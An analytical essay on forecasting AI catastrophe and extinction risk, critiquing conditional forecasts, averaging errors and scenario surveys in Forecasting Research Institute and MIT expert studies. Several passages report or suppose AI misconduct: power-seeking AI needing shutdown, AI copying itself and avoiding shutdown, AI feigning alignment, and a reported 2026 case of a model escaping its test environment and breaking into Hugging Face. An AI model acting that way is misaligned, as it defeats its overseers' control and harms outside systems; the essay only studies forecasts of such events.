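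| | DAGGRE | SciCast, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Foreign events | Science and technology |
| Start | September 2011 | November 2013 |
| Questions at a time | About 100 | About 1,000 |
| Users a month | About 300 | About 3,000 |

The clearest accuracy result is in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets*, where Berea, Maxwell and Twardy report that in its first year their market substantially beat a baseline that averaged people's forecasts. The team had not yet linked the questions, so the result supports prediction markets in general but doesn't show whether conditional links improve accuracy. Measuring that would require the same kind of traders to forecast the same questions with and without links.

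Traders' limited attention is likely to restrict how much links between questions can improve forecasts. A thousand questions make 499,500 pairs, or more than 160 for each of SciCast's 3,000 expected users. If the network has no path between two events, the market treats them as independent, even if no trader has considered the pair. The resulting map would be coherent throughout but well informed only where people had traded. Its conditional prices would still describe associations rather than the effects of policies.

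### Correcting forecasts of AI catastrophe

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions whose answers researchers already knew or could check within months. The students forecast share prices for a single quarter, and Yuan and colleagues tested their method on questions published from May to July 2026. Researchers can't check forecasts of extinction by 2100 that soon. Training a model to reconcile forecasts also requires known outcomes, so researchers would have to train a model for AI catastrophe on very different subjects, such as elections and share prices.

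Coherence weighting looks the least transferable. It worked for the moon landing because some students knew the answer, and their knowledge kept their numbers consistent. No one has comparable knowledge of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The most coherent people on a panel might be those who have thought hardest about it, or those with a simple theory they apply to every question. The formula also measures contradictions in percentage points, so it penalizes contradictions between small probabilities only lightly. With β at 10, the person who put extinction at 2% and the death of a tenth of humanity at 0.1% would keep 87% of full weight, while the one who gave a treaty 70% and its absence 50% would keep only 24%. For rare events, analysts would do better to measure contradictions in ratios or odds.

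Correction is easier to defend because a calculation needs coherent inputs, but it can make an accurate answer worse. Suppose the R, I, C forecaster correctly reports a 3.34% chance of catastrophe. The forecaster is then asked for the chance that both an incident and a catastrophe happen, but misreads this as the chance of catastrophe if an incident happens, and answers 10% instead of 2.6%. The chance of both events can't exceed the chance of catastrophe, so the program changes both answers to 6.67%. This lowers the total Brier penalty whatever happens, as the theorem guarantees, but it also doubles the estimated risk of catastrophe because the forecaster misread a different question.

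A careful reader could not detect this from a published figure of 6.67%, but could from the original 3.34% and 10%, because 10% is exactly what this forecaster believes about catastrophe after an incident. Analysts should therefore publish the original answers beside the corrected ones, and ask the forecaster about any large change before using it. For small probabilities, they should judge the size of a change by its ratio, because a move from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point but makes the risk ten times as high.

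## The conditional-tree study of AI extinction risk

Between 2022 and 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which nearer-term events would most change people's forecasts of AI-caused human extinction by 2100. McCaslin and colleagues published the results in August 2024. The study is a useful test of conditional forecasting because one small group judged several of these events one at a time and later judged four of them in every combination.

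### From interviews to forecasting questions

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Three were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The other 21 were experts the researchers found through their funders and their own contacts. These experts were unusually worried, with 13 of the 21 putting the chance of extinction above 10%. The median expert in an earlier tournament run by the Institute had said 3%.

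Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. They then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise their probability of extinction a lot. Most then did the same for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Even so, people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more likely ones. On average, the events they chose multiplied their extinction forecasts by 1.9.

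A writing team turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise criteria, sometimes changing their meaning. One expert had imagined AI systems depriving many people of control over their own lives, followed by an inadequate response. The final question, called "administrative disempowerment", leaves out the response. Its answer is yes if any one of several things happens by 2030, such as AI systems keeping 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or cutting off 1% of a country's population from their money for a year.

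Eight superforecasters, all skeptical of the risk, then screened the questions, spending about a minute on each. Five people who knew the concerned experts' views well screened the questions on the experts' behalf. In the main survey, in July 2023, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, of which 11 came from the interviews and two were popular questions from forecasting sites. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six of these questions, chosen at random, so only four to six experts answered any one question. A later survey gave the superforecasters two more questions from the interviews and eight more popular ones.

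The stand-ins predicted the experts' judgments poorly. As a check, the researchers included a question drawn at random from those that both the superforecasters and the stand-ins had ranked in the bottom half. The experts ranked this question, about AI systems buying goods on their own, second among the questions for 2030. The screening may therefore have removed questions that the experts would have found more useful than the ones they saw.

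### Measuring value of information

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much each answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no event with probability p is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. With U for extinction and c for the indicator, the value of information is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty the forecaster expects to have after learning the answer:

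VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U|c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U|not c))]

Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% has very little uncertainty to remove, so the paper mostly reports VOI as a percentage of H(P(U)), the most uncertainty any question could remove.

One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1% and administrative disempowerment at 0.5%, and said disempowerment would raise the extinction forecast to 10%. If disempowerment doesn't happen, the extinction forecast has to fall to (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5%, or about 0.05%.

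| | Chance | Extinction forecast | Uncertainty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | – | 0.1% | 0.0114 |
| Disempowerment happens | 0.5% | 10% | 0.4690 |
| It doesn't happen | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.0062 |

The average uncertainty after the answer is 0.005 × 0.4690 + 0.995 × 0.0062 = 0.0085 bits, a reduction of 25%. Disempowerment would make this person far less sure that humanity will survive, but the much more likely result is no disempowerment, which would halve an already small risk.

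This measure gives large updates a lot of weight. A second forecaster who also puts the risk at 0.1% might give disempowerment an 18% chance and expect it to raise the risk by half. That forecaster's score would be only 0.3%, even though they consider disempowerment 36 times as likely as the first forecaster does.

The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, but not whether the change would make the forecast more accurate or whether a government could act on the information.

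### What the two groups expected to learn from

On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a 0.25% chance and the experts gave it 16.8%. The table shows each group's average forecasts for seven of the indicators. "Information" is the share of uncertainty about extinction that learning the indicator's outcome would remove.

| Indicator | Superforecasters: chance | Relative risk | Information | Experts: chance | Relative risk | Information |
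|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.64% |
| Extinction-level pathogens judged feasible and cheap by 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% | – | – | – |
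| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| High AI spending and little attention to safety by 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

On average, each interview question for 2030 would remove only 1.2% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. For the experts, the 2030 questions averaged 0.63%, including one popular question from a forecasting site. The experts expected to learn much more from later events, which averaged 5.9%. That difference was statistically significant (p = .043) and persisted when any one question or respondent was removed. If the experts are right, the most informative events may come too late to be much use as warnings.

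The rankings of individual questions are much less reliable. After correction for the number of comparisons, no two questions differed significantly within either group. Administrative disempowerment ranked first among the superforecasters' 2030 questions because of the person in the worked example, whose score was 25%. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. They gave the event a mean chance of 18%, but assuming it happened hardly changed their extinction forecasts, and one thought it would make extinction less likely. The top question for 2050, which concerned a million deaths, also ranked first because of one forecaster's strong opinion.

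McCaslin and colleagues defend using plain averages by arguing that one unusual answer in a small sample may represent a real faction. That's reasonable if the person would give the same answer again. The same people took part in a one-minute screening round two months before the main survey, which allows a rough check. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between people's information scores in the two rounds was 0.03, or practically zero. The person with the 25% score for disempowerment had scored it only 1.8% in the screening round, and the same person's score for the pathogen question fell from 43% to 1.2%. Everyone scored the revenue question at zero in the screening round, but it ranked second in the main survey.

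Some of this instability is to be expected, since twenty minutes' thought should change a one-minute answer and the pathogen question was incomplete when the forecasters first saw it. Scores for the later questions were far more stable, with a correlation of 0.99, but this high correlation is probably mostly due to the question about a million deaths. That question scored over 6% both times because of one respondent. Correlations for the low-scoring questions were only 0.1 to 0.4.

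Some updates also went in a puzzling direction. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the study, a reader, Will Aldred, asked why experts thought a warning like administrative disempowerment would raise the risk, since it might also frighten governments into acting. The Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that they may have doubted this kind of harm would provoke a useful response. It added that in its adversarial collaboration, which involved many of the same people, warning events that killed many people or did great damage lowered the concerned group's forecasts. The question's wording may also have contributed. The expert who proposed the event had included an inadequate response, but the forecasters had to guess what the response would be.

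### The ninefold advantage over popular questions

The study's main comparison is between the interview questions and popular questions about AI on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. For 2030, the superforecasters rated the interview questions nine times as informative on average (p = .025). For 2050–2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones.

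Some popular questions scored 0.00%, including whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess and whether an AI will generate a full-length film. These superforecasters would learn nothing about extinction from the answers. About 20% of the topic labels for the full set of 75 interview questions concerned harms from AI, compared with 7% for a collection of 265 questions from forecasting sites.

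The size of the advantage depends on individual respondents. Without the 25% score for administrative disempowerment, the average for the 2030 interview questions would fall from 1.2% to about 0.8%, and the advantage would fall from ninefold to roughly sixfold. Among the later interview questions, the one about a million deaths accounts for two-thirds of the total score.

The selection also favoured the interview questions. The researchers chose most of them from a pool of 75 because they had scored well in screening, which was done partly with the same superforecasters who judged the final set. They chose the popular questions by number of participants. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting sites aren't trying to find informative questions, so it's unsurprising that a deliberate search did better. A stricter comparison would screen both pools the same way and have new forecasters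 judge the questions that passed.

The method was also labor-intensive, requiring 24 interviews, a team of question writers and hours of forecasting. The experts were much keener to suggest questions than to judge them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions, perhaps with help from language models. The screening only weakly predicted the experts' later ratings, so a simpler version might work almost as well.

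### Impossible answers from individuals

Forecasters' first answers often implied that an indicator and extinction together were more likely than extinction overall, which is impossible. The survey software tested each question for this error by checking that P(c) × P(U|c) was less than P(U), where c is the indicator and U is extinction. If an answer failed, the software asked the respondent once to revise it, and the researchers followed up on any remaining errors.

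McCaslin and colleagues cite the early mistakes as one reason to doubt that conditional forecasts are reliable. They also point out that most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of two years or less, while their questions ran from 2030 to 2100.

That single check is nearly enough for someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, but it can miss errors by someone who thinks it likely. For example, an expert might put extinction at 60% and an indicator at 70%, and say the indicator would lower the extinction forecast to 40%. Multiplying 70% by 40% gives 28%, which is below 60%, so the answers pass. But the chance of extinction without the indicator would have to be (60% − 28%) / 30%, or about 107%. A second check, that P(U|not c) is no more than 100%, would catch this.

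The software didn't compare answers about different indicators, but the main survey's structure makes this less of a problem. Every conditional forecast linked one indicator to extinction, so the links form a star with no loops. By Vorob'ev's theorem, a joint distribution exists as long as each link is coherent, unless one indicator's definition logically implies or rules out another. Coherence is easy to achieve here because forecasters didn't have to say how the indicators were related to each other, but their answers therefore don't show how the forecast would change if two indicators both occurred.

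### Impossible averages

Averaging conditional forecasts can break their coherence, and in this study it did. The published averages for administrative disempowerment are a 16% chance and a relative risk of 13.4. For any one coherent forecaster,

P(c) × P(U|c) / P(U) = P(c|U)

Multiplying an indicator's probability by the factor by which it raises extinction risk gives the chance that the indicator happened in a future that ends in extinction, so the product can't be more than 1. For disempowerment, the group's averages give 0.16 × 13.4 = 2.1. With the group's 0.25% baseline for extinction, the chance of extinction without disempowerment would be about −0.34%.

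McCaslin and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their description of the unusual respondent shows how the problem arose. That person gave a 0.5% chance and a relative risk of 100, for a product of 0.5. The other seven gave an average chance of 18% and an average relative risk of about 1, for products of around 0.18. All of these products are possible. But averaging the chances and the relative risks separately combines one person's very large update with the others' much higher probability, so the result doesn't represent any respondent's beliefs.

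Averaging the probability of both events instead avoids this problem, as it does for any panel's conditional forecasts. The unusual respondent gave both events a probability of 0.05%. Replacing each of the other seven respondents' answers with their group average gives a pooled chance of extinction given disempowerment of about 0.31%, a relative risk of roughly 1.2 instead of 13.4. This is an estimate, since the seven individuals' answers may be related in ways that their averages don't show, but the difference is far too large for that to explain all of it.

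The question about a million deaths has the same fault. Its averages multiply to about 1.4, above the limit of 1, although the paper uses a different kind of average for the probabilities of the later indicators. The limit means that someone who gives an indicator a 17% chance can't multiply their forecast by more than six if it occurs. None of the experts' averages in the table breaks the limit, mainly because their relative risks were smaller.

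The information scores avoid this problem because the researchers calculated them for each person before averaging. The paper warns that its average updates and average information scores can give quite different impressions. But readers are likely to remember the relative risks, and anyone who enters them into a network with the average probabilities will start from contradictory inputs.

### Four indicators in sixteen combinations

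Ratings of individual indicators aren't enough to fill in a tree with several, so in early 2024 the researchers asked the superforecasters about combinations of them. They chose four indicators: disempowerment, feasible pathogens, a million deaths and the shutdown of a power-seeking AI. Each can happen or not, which makes 16 scenarios. Seven people gave a probability for every scenario and a probability of extinction if that scenario occurred.

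These answers amount to 31 independent numbers, which fully specify the joint distribution of five events. Because the scenarios don't overlap, a person's answers are coherent as long as their 16 scenario probabilities add up to 100%.

The results come from trying to get the same answers by multiplying the four average relative risks from the earlier surveys. McCaslin and colleagues didn't try this shortcut, but their figures make the comparison possible.

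| What happens | Relative risk when asked directly | Product of the separate relative risks |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens are feasible and AI kills a million people | 6.6 | 44 |
| All four indicators | 10.7 | about 1,400 |
| None of the four | 0.3 | – |

Multiplying the original 0.25% baseline by 13.4 × 1.9 × 23.2 × 2.4 gives a 354% chance of extinction. When asked directly, the group gave answers that imply about 10%. One likely reason for the gap is that the indicators overlap. Someone who already knows that AI has killed a million people would raise their forecast only slightly after learning that a power-seeking AI had been shut down.

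But the size of the gap reflects the averaging more than overlap. Replacing 13.4 with the pooled estimate of 1.2 cuts the product to about 127. The 23.2 for a million deaths also depends heavily on one person. If better averaging reduced it to 1.2 as well, the product would be about 6.6, which is below the group's direct answer of 10.7. Multiplying these published averages therefore gives an absurd result, but the comparison doesn't show how far wrong the shortcut would be for a typical forecaster. An analyst with the individual answers could test this by multiplying each person's own relative risks and comparing the result with the same person's forecast for all four events.

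The group's baseline extinction forecast also rose between the surveys, from 0.25% to 0.94% in the combinations survey. Two people had raised their forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios might have caused the increase. Support theory would predict the second effect, because describing specific ways a disaster could happen tends to make it seem more likely.

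Those two changes don't fully account for the new figure. The original eight forecasts added up to about 2%, and the two increases add 3.5 percentage points, so seven people could average at most about 0.8%. The rest probably comes from how the researchers combined the answers. They averaged the scenario probabilities and the extinction probabilities separately, then calculated the group's baseline from the two sets of averages. This produces a coherent distribution, but its baseline needn't match the average of the individual baselines.

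The figure of 10.7 is more sensible than 1,400, but it may still largely reflect one person's view of the danger, because the person who forecast 4.2% also accounts for about three-quarters or more of the seven forecasts' total.

### Why "no aligned AGI" moved the groups in opposite directions

For the experts, the most informative question was whether the world would still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2070. An AI system would qualify as one if it did very well on tests of general knowledge and programming, passed the best available alignment tests, and convinced leading safety researchers that it was really aligned and not just pretending to share human aims. Assuming that no system had qualified by 2070, the experts' extinction forecasts were 1.5 times as high as without that assumption, and the superforecasters' were 0.8 times as high.

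The answer could be yes either because nobody has built AGI, in which case it can't have killed anyone, or because AGI exists and nobody has managed to align it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters were thinking mainly of a world without AGI. The experts' answers make sense if they considered AGI by 2070 very likely and so took a yes as a sign of failed alignment.

This difference is enough to reverse the update, as an example with two hypothetical forecasters shows. Both put the risk of extinction at zero without AGI, 2% with aligned AGI and 30% with unaligned AGI. Both give a 40% chance of no aligned AGI.

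| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 38% | 10% |
| Unaligned AGI | 2% | 30% |
| Aligned AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Extinction risk overall | 1.8% | 10.2% |
| Extinction risk if there is no aligned AGI | 1.5% | 22.5% |
| Relative risk | 0.83 | 2.2 |

A and B agree about how dangerous each kind of world would be and disagree only about which kind a "yes" answer would indicate. Splitting the question in two, first whether AGI exists and then whether it is aligned, would show where they disagree. It would also make the answer more useful as a warning, since a government would respond very differently to an absence of AGI than to a failure to align it.

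The real groups probably also differ in other ways. Every expert in the survey was worried about AI and every superforecaster was skeptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of a person's views. Separating the two would require skeptical experts and worried superforecasters.

### The indicators since publication

In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues posted the extinction question and four indicators on Metaculus, and similar questions went up on Manifold. None of the indicators is due to resolve before 2030. The available readings run from October 2024 to May 2026.

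Extinction itself attracted the most forecasters. In October 2025, 76 people on Metaculus put lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024) at 2%, between the averages of the study's two groups. Far fewer people forecast the indicators, and they disagreed more:

- Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* was at 7.9% in January 2025, with 16 forecasters. Manifold's market of the same name was at 34% in December 2025, with five traders.
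- Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024) was at 40% in September 2025, after a jump of 20 percentage points in a week. Manifold's version had been at 25% that April, with three traders.
- Metaculus' question on the shutdown of a power-seeking AI by 2050 was at 70% in October 2024, and Manifold's version was at 66% in May 2025. Both are well above the superforecasters' 38%. For a yes, the behaviour can be as simple as hacking, but the developers must also try to disable or destroy the system, and it must have cost at least $5 million to develop.

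The fourth indicator has a different meaning on Metaculus than in the study. In the study, the answer was yes only if AI killed over a million people *and* the response was ineffective. Metaculus' 2024 question assumes the deaths and covers only whether the policy response would be insufficient. Its forecast rose from 75% in December 2024 to 80% in October 2025. The 80% doesn't conflict with the superforecasters' 6% in the study, because both would be correct if the chance of the deaths were 7.5%.

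Manifold also has a market for extinction conditional on each indicator, and its prices contradict each other. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* gave these figures:

| Indicator | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it doesn't | Overall risk implied by Manifold's indicator price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI shut down | 45% | 13% | 34% |
| Administrative disempowerment | 34% | 8% | 17% |
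| Deep-learning revenue keeps doubling | 13% | 5% | 7% |

The last column weights the two conditional prices by the chance of the indicator. Its three figures should agree because they all estimate the risk of the same event. The indicator prices are up to 13 months older than the conditional prices, but updating them could hardly remove the conflict. The conditional prices in the first row imply an overall risk of at least 13%, while those in the third imply a risk of at most 13%. These rows can agree only if revenue is certain to keep doubling and no power-seeking AI is ever shut down.

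Only two people had traded in this market, so its prices are very weak evidence about the actual risk. Anyone who noticed the contradiction could have profited by trading against it, but so little money was at stake that few people had a reason to look.

A better test of the study will be possible in 2030, when the first indicators are settled. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the original participants for new extinction forecasts and comparing them with the forecasts they had expected to make. For instance, if administrative disempowerment has happened, the person who expected to move from 0.1% to 10% can say whether they did. This would show whether people can predict how they will change their minds, but not whether their new forecasts are more accurate than their old ones.

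## Other expert panels on what would raise or lower AI risk

The conditional-tree study had so few forecasters that one unusual answer could change a ranking. The newest evidence comes from a much larger group, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

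Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. They answered for two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

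| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This was a separate question, so we can't tell from the answers whether experts would find a restriction reassuring or take it as a sign that AI had become dangerous.

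The panel also forecast catastrophes of the same size from any cause. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The Institute divided each expert's AI forecast by the same expert's total, and the median share for AI was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. These figures imply a roughly 5% chance of catastrophe from other causes in both scenarios, so experts apparently expected rapid progress to add danger from AI without much reducing the danger from other causes.

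The share depends partly on how people classify disasters. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate from AI. Two people who expect the same wars and pandemics could therefore attribute very different shares to AI.

### Testing the scenario forecasts

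The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall forecast of an AI catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If the forecasts are coherent, the overall forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts for each scenario. The Institute's summary gives no risk forecast for LEAP's third scenario, moderate progress, but we can calculate what it would have to be.

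In 2025 the average expert's answers gave slow progress 28% and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. For 2050, the slow and rapid scenarios then contribute

0.28 × 1% + 0.23 × 5% = 1.43%

The risk with moderate progress has to be about 1.2% for the total to reach 2%. The same calculation for 2030 gives 0.10%. The forecasts can therefore be consistent, but only if moderate progress is barely more dangerous than slow progress.

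The test also works without the 2025 weights. Assuming moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, the overall risk by 2050 can be 2% only if the chance of rapid progress is 25% or less. The forecasts for 2030 give a limit of 24%.

Many people would now put the chance of rapid progress higher. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026 (Live Science, "Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). Someone who accepts the panel's scenario forecasts but gives rapid progress a 50% chance should put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 3% or more.

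One of the test's two problems is that the 28% and 23% aren't really probabilities, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The survey asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That expert should forecast that 36% of the panel will choose "rapid". An answer of 23% from an expert with the same view of the panel would imply only a 4% chance of rapid progress.

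The Institute corrected its report, which had described the answers as probabilities. It defended the question, arguing that researchers can score a forecast of a vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been. Titotal suggests also asking for respondents' own probabilities, and suspects that many experts gave those anyway. At least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

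The other problem is that medians don't have to add up, even if every forecaster is coherent. In this invented panel, progress is either slow or rapid:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| B | 50% | 1% | 2% | 1.5% |
| C | 90% | 2% | 30% | 27.2% |
| Median | 50% | 1% | 10% | 1.5% |

The first three medians imply an overall risk of 5.5%, but the median overall risk is 1.5%. The near match in the LEAP figures is therefore only weak evidence that the experts were coherent. A proper test would compare each expert's own answers.

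The scenarios also bundle many events together. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …*, a critical forum post, quotes the 2025 description of slow progress, which covers scientific research, freelance programming, songwriting, self-driving cars and robots that unload dishwashers. The critic thought this was far too much progress for the slowest option, but one of the report's authors replied that some panelists believed AI had already reached that level. The panel gave no forecast for a future in which AI advances rapidly in science but slowly in robotics.

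### Twenty-two people and 250 possible cruxes

Before LEAP began, the Institute tried to find events that would bring opposing forecasters closer to agreement. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. They chose participants for their opposing views, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

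The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that each took about ten minutes to answer, and then developed four that each took about an hour.

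One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic, since each person's possible future forecasts must average out to their present one. If two people assign a crux the same probability, and the same person would be more worried however it resolved, their expected gap equals their present one. They can usually expect the gap to narrow only if they disagree about how likely the crux is.

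For example, suppose a concerned forecaster gives dangerous abilities an 80% chance of appearing, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 24% if they do and 4% if they don't, or 20% overall. A skeptic gives the abilities a 10% chance, with risks of 2% and 0.1%, or about 0.3% overall. The gap between the two forecasters, about 20 percentage points, would fall to 4 if the abilities don't appear and rise to 22 if they do. This crux would be very useful, but the participants found nothing like it. Experts and superforecasters in the Institute's 2022 tournament had also often agreed about the near future of AI while disagreeing about extinction.

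The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about making AI systems safe, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power, so answering one group's questions would often not change the other group's forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the typical value of such questions with a concerned participant who puts AI risk at 25% and gives an event a 20% chance. The participant's forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, which removes about 5% of the uncertainty.

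Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mainly take such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That's sensible for an individual, but a network that included both the evidence and the peers' reaction to it would probably count the evidence twice.

The groups barely converged, even though they could summarise each other's arguments well. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public responded after GPT-4's release, rather than to anything the skeptics had said.

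Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next 1,000 years, and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the median forecast was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the skeptics. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle whether AI will replace humans as the main force in 2045 or 2450.

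The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned group started from the history of more intelligent species driving others to extinction. The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, so asking the same 22 people again would show whether such events change their forecasts as they expected.

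### Extinction forecasts that assume advanced AI

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity. In a follow-up survey, the Institute asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the economy as much as such AI would. The table shows the median answers of 78 superforecasters and just over 20 experts.

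| Extinction forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI, and the experts' tripled. Some of that increase may come from a change in wording. The original question was about AI killing all but 5,000 people, while the later one was about human extinction and named no cause, so people who answered it literally would have included nuclear war and pandemics.

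A single forecaster who held the superforecasters' median views could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, because at that probability, a 1% chance of extinction given AGI already accounts for their entire 0.225% forecast of extinction by 2100. Someone who now considers AGI by 2070 almost certain, but accepts the superforecasters' conditional forecast, should put extinction by 2100 at about 1%, which is still half of the experts' original 2%.

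Some evidence suggests that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. These four misses are closer to one mistake than to four, because AI progressing faster than expected would explain them all.

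The experts were about as accurate as the other group across all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

The forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Their records so far therefore offer little help in choosing between 0.225% and 2%.

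### The MIT panel's 24 risks

In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues from MIT and the University of Queensland published a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk separately, estimating for each the chance of every level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, within five years.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts to consider two futures. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts. The experts estimated that these mitigations would cut the number of risks with at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic from 18 to five. The remaining five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.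 Even then, all 24 risks in the study had a more than 5% chance of turning catastrophic.

This comparison comes closer to a causal question than asking how risky the world would be if governments happened to sign a treaty, because the experts know which policy to imagine. But "pragmatic mitigations" doesn't name a particular law or safeguard, so the answers can't guide a choice between policies. Counting the risks above 10% can also mislead, because a risk that falls from 40% to 11% still counts, while one that falls from 10.5% to 9.5% doesn't.

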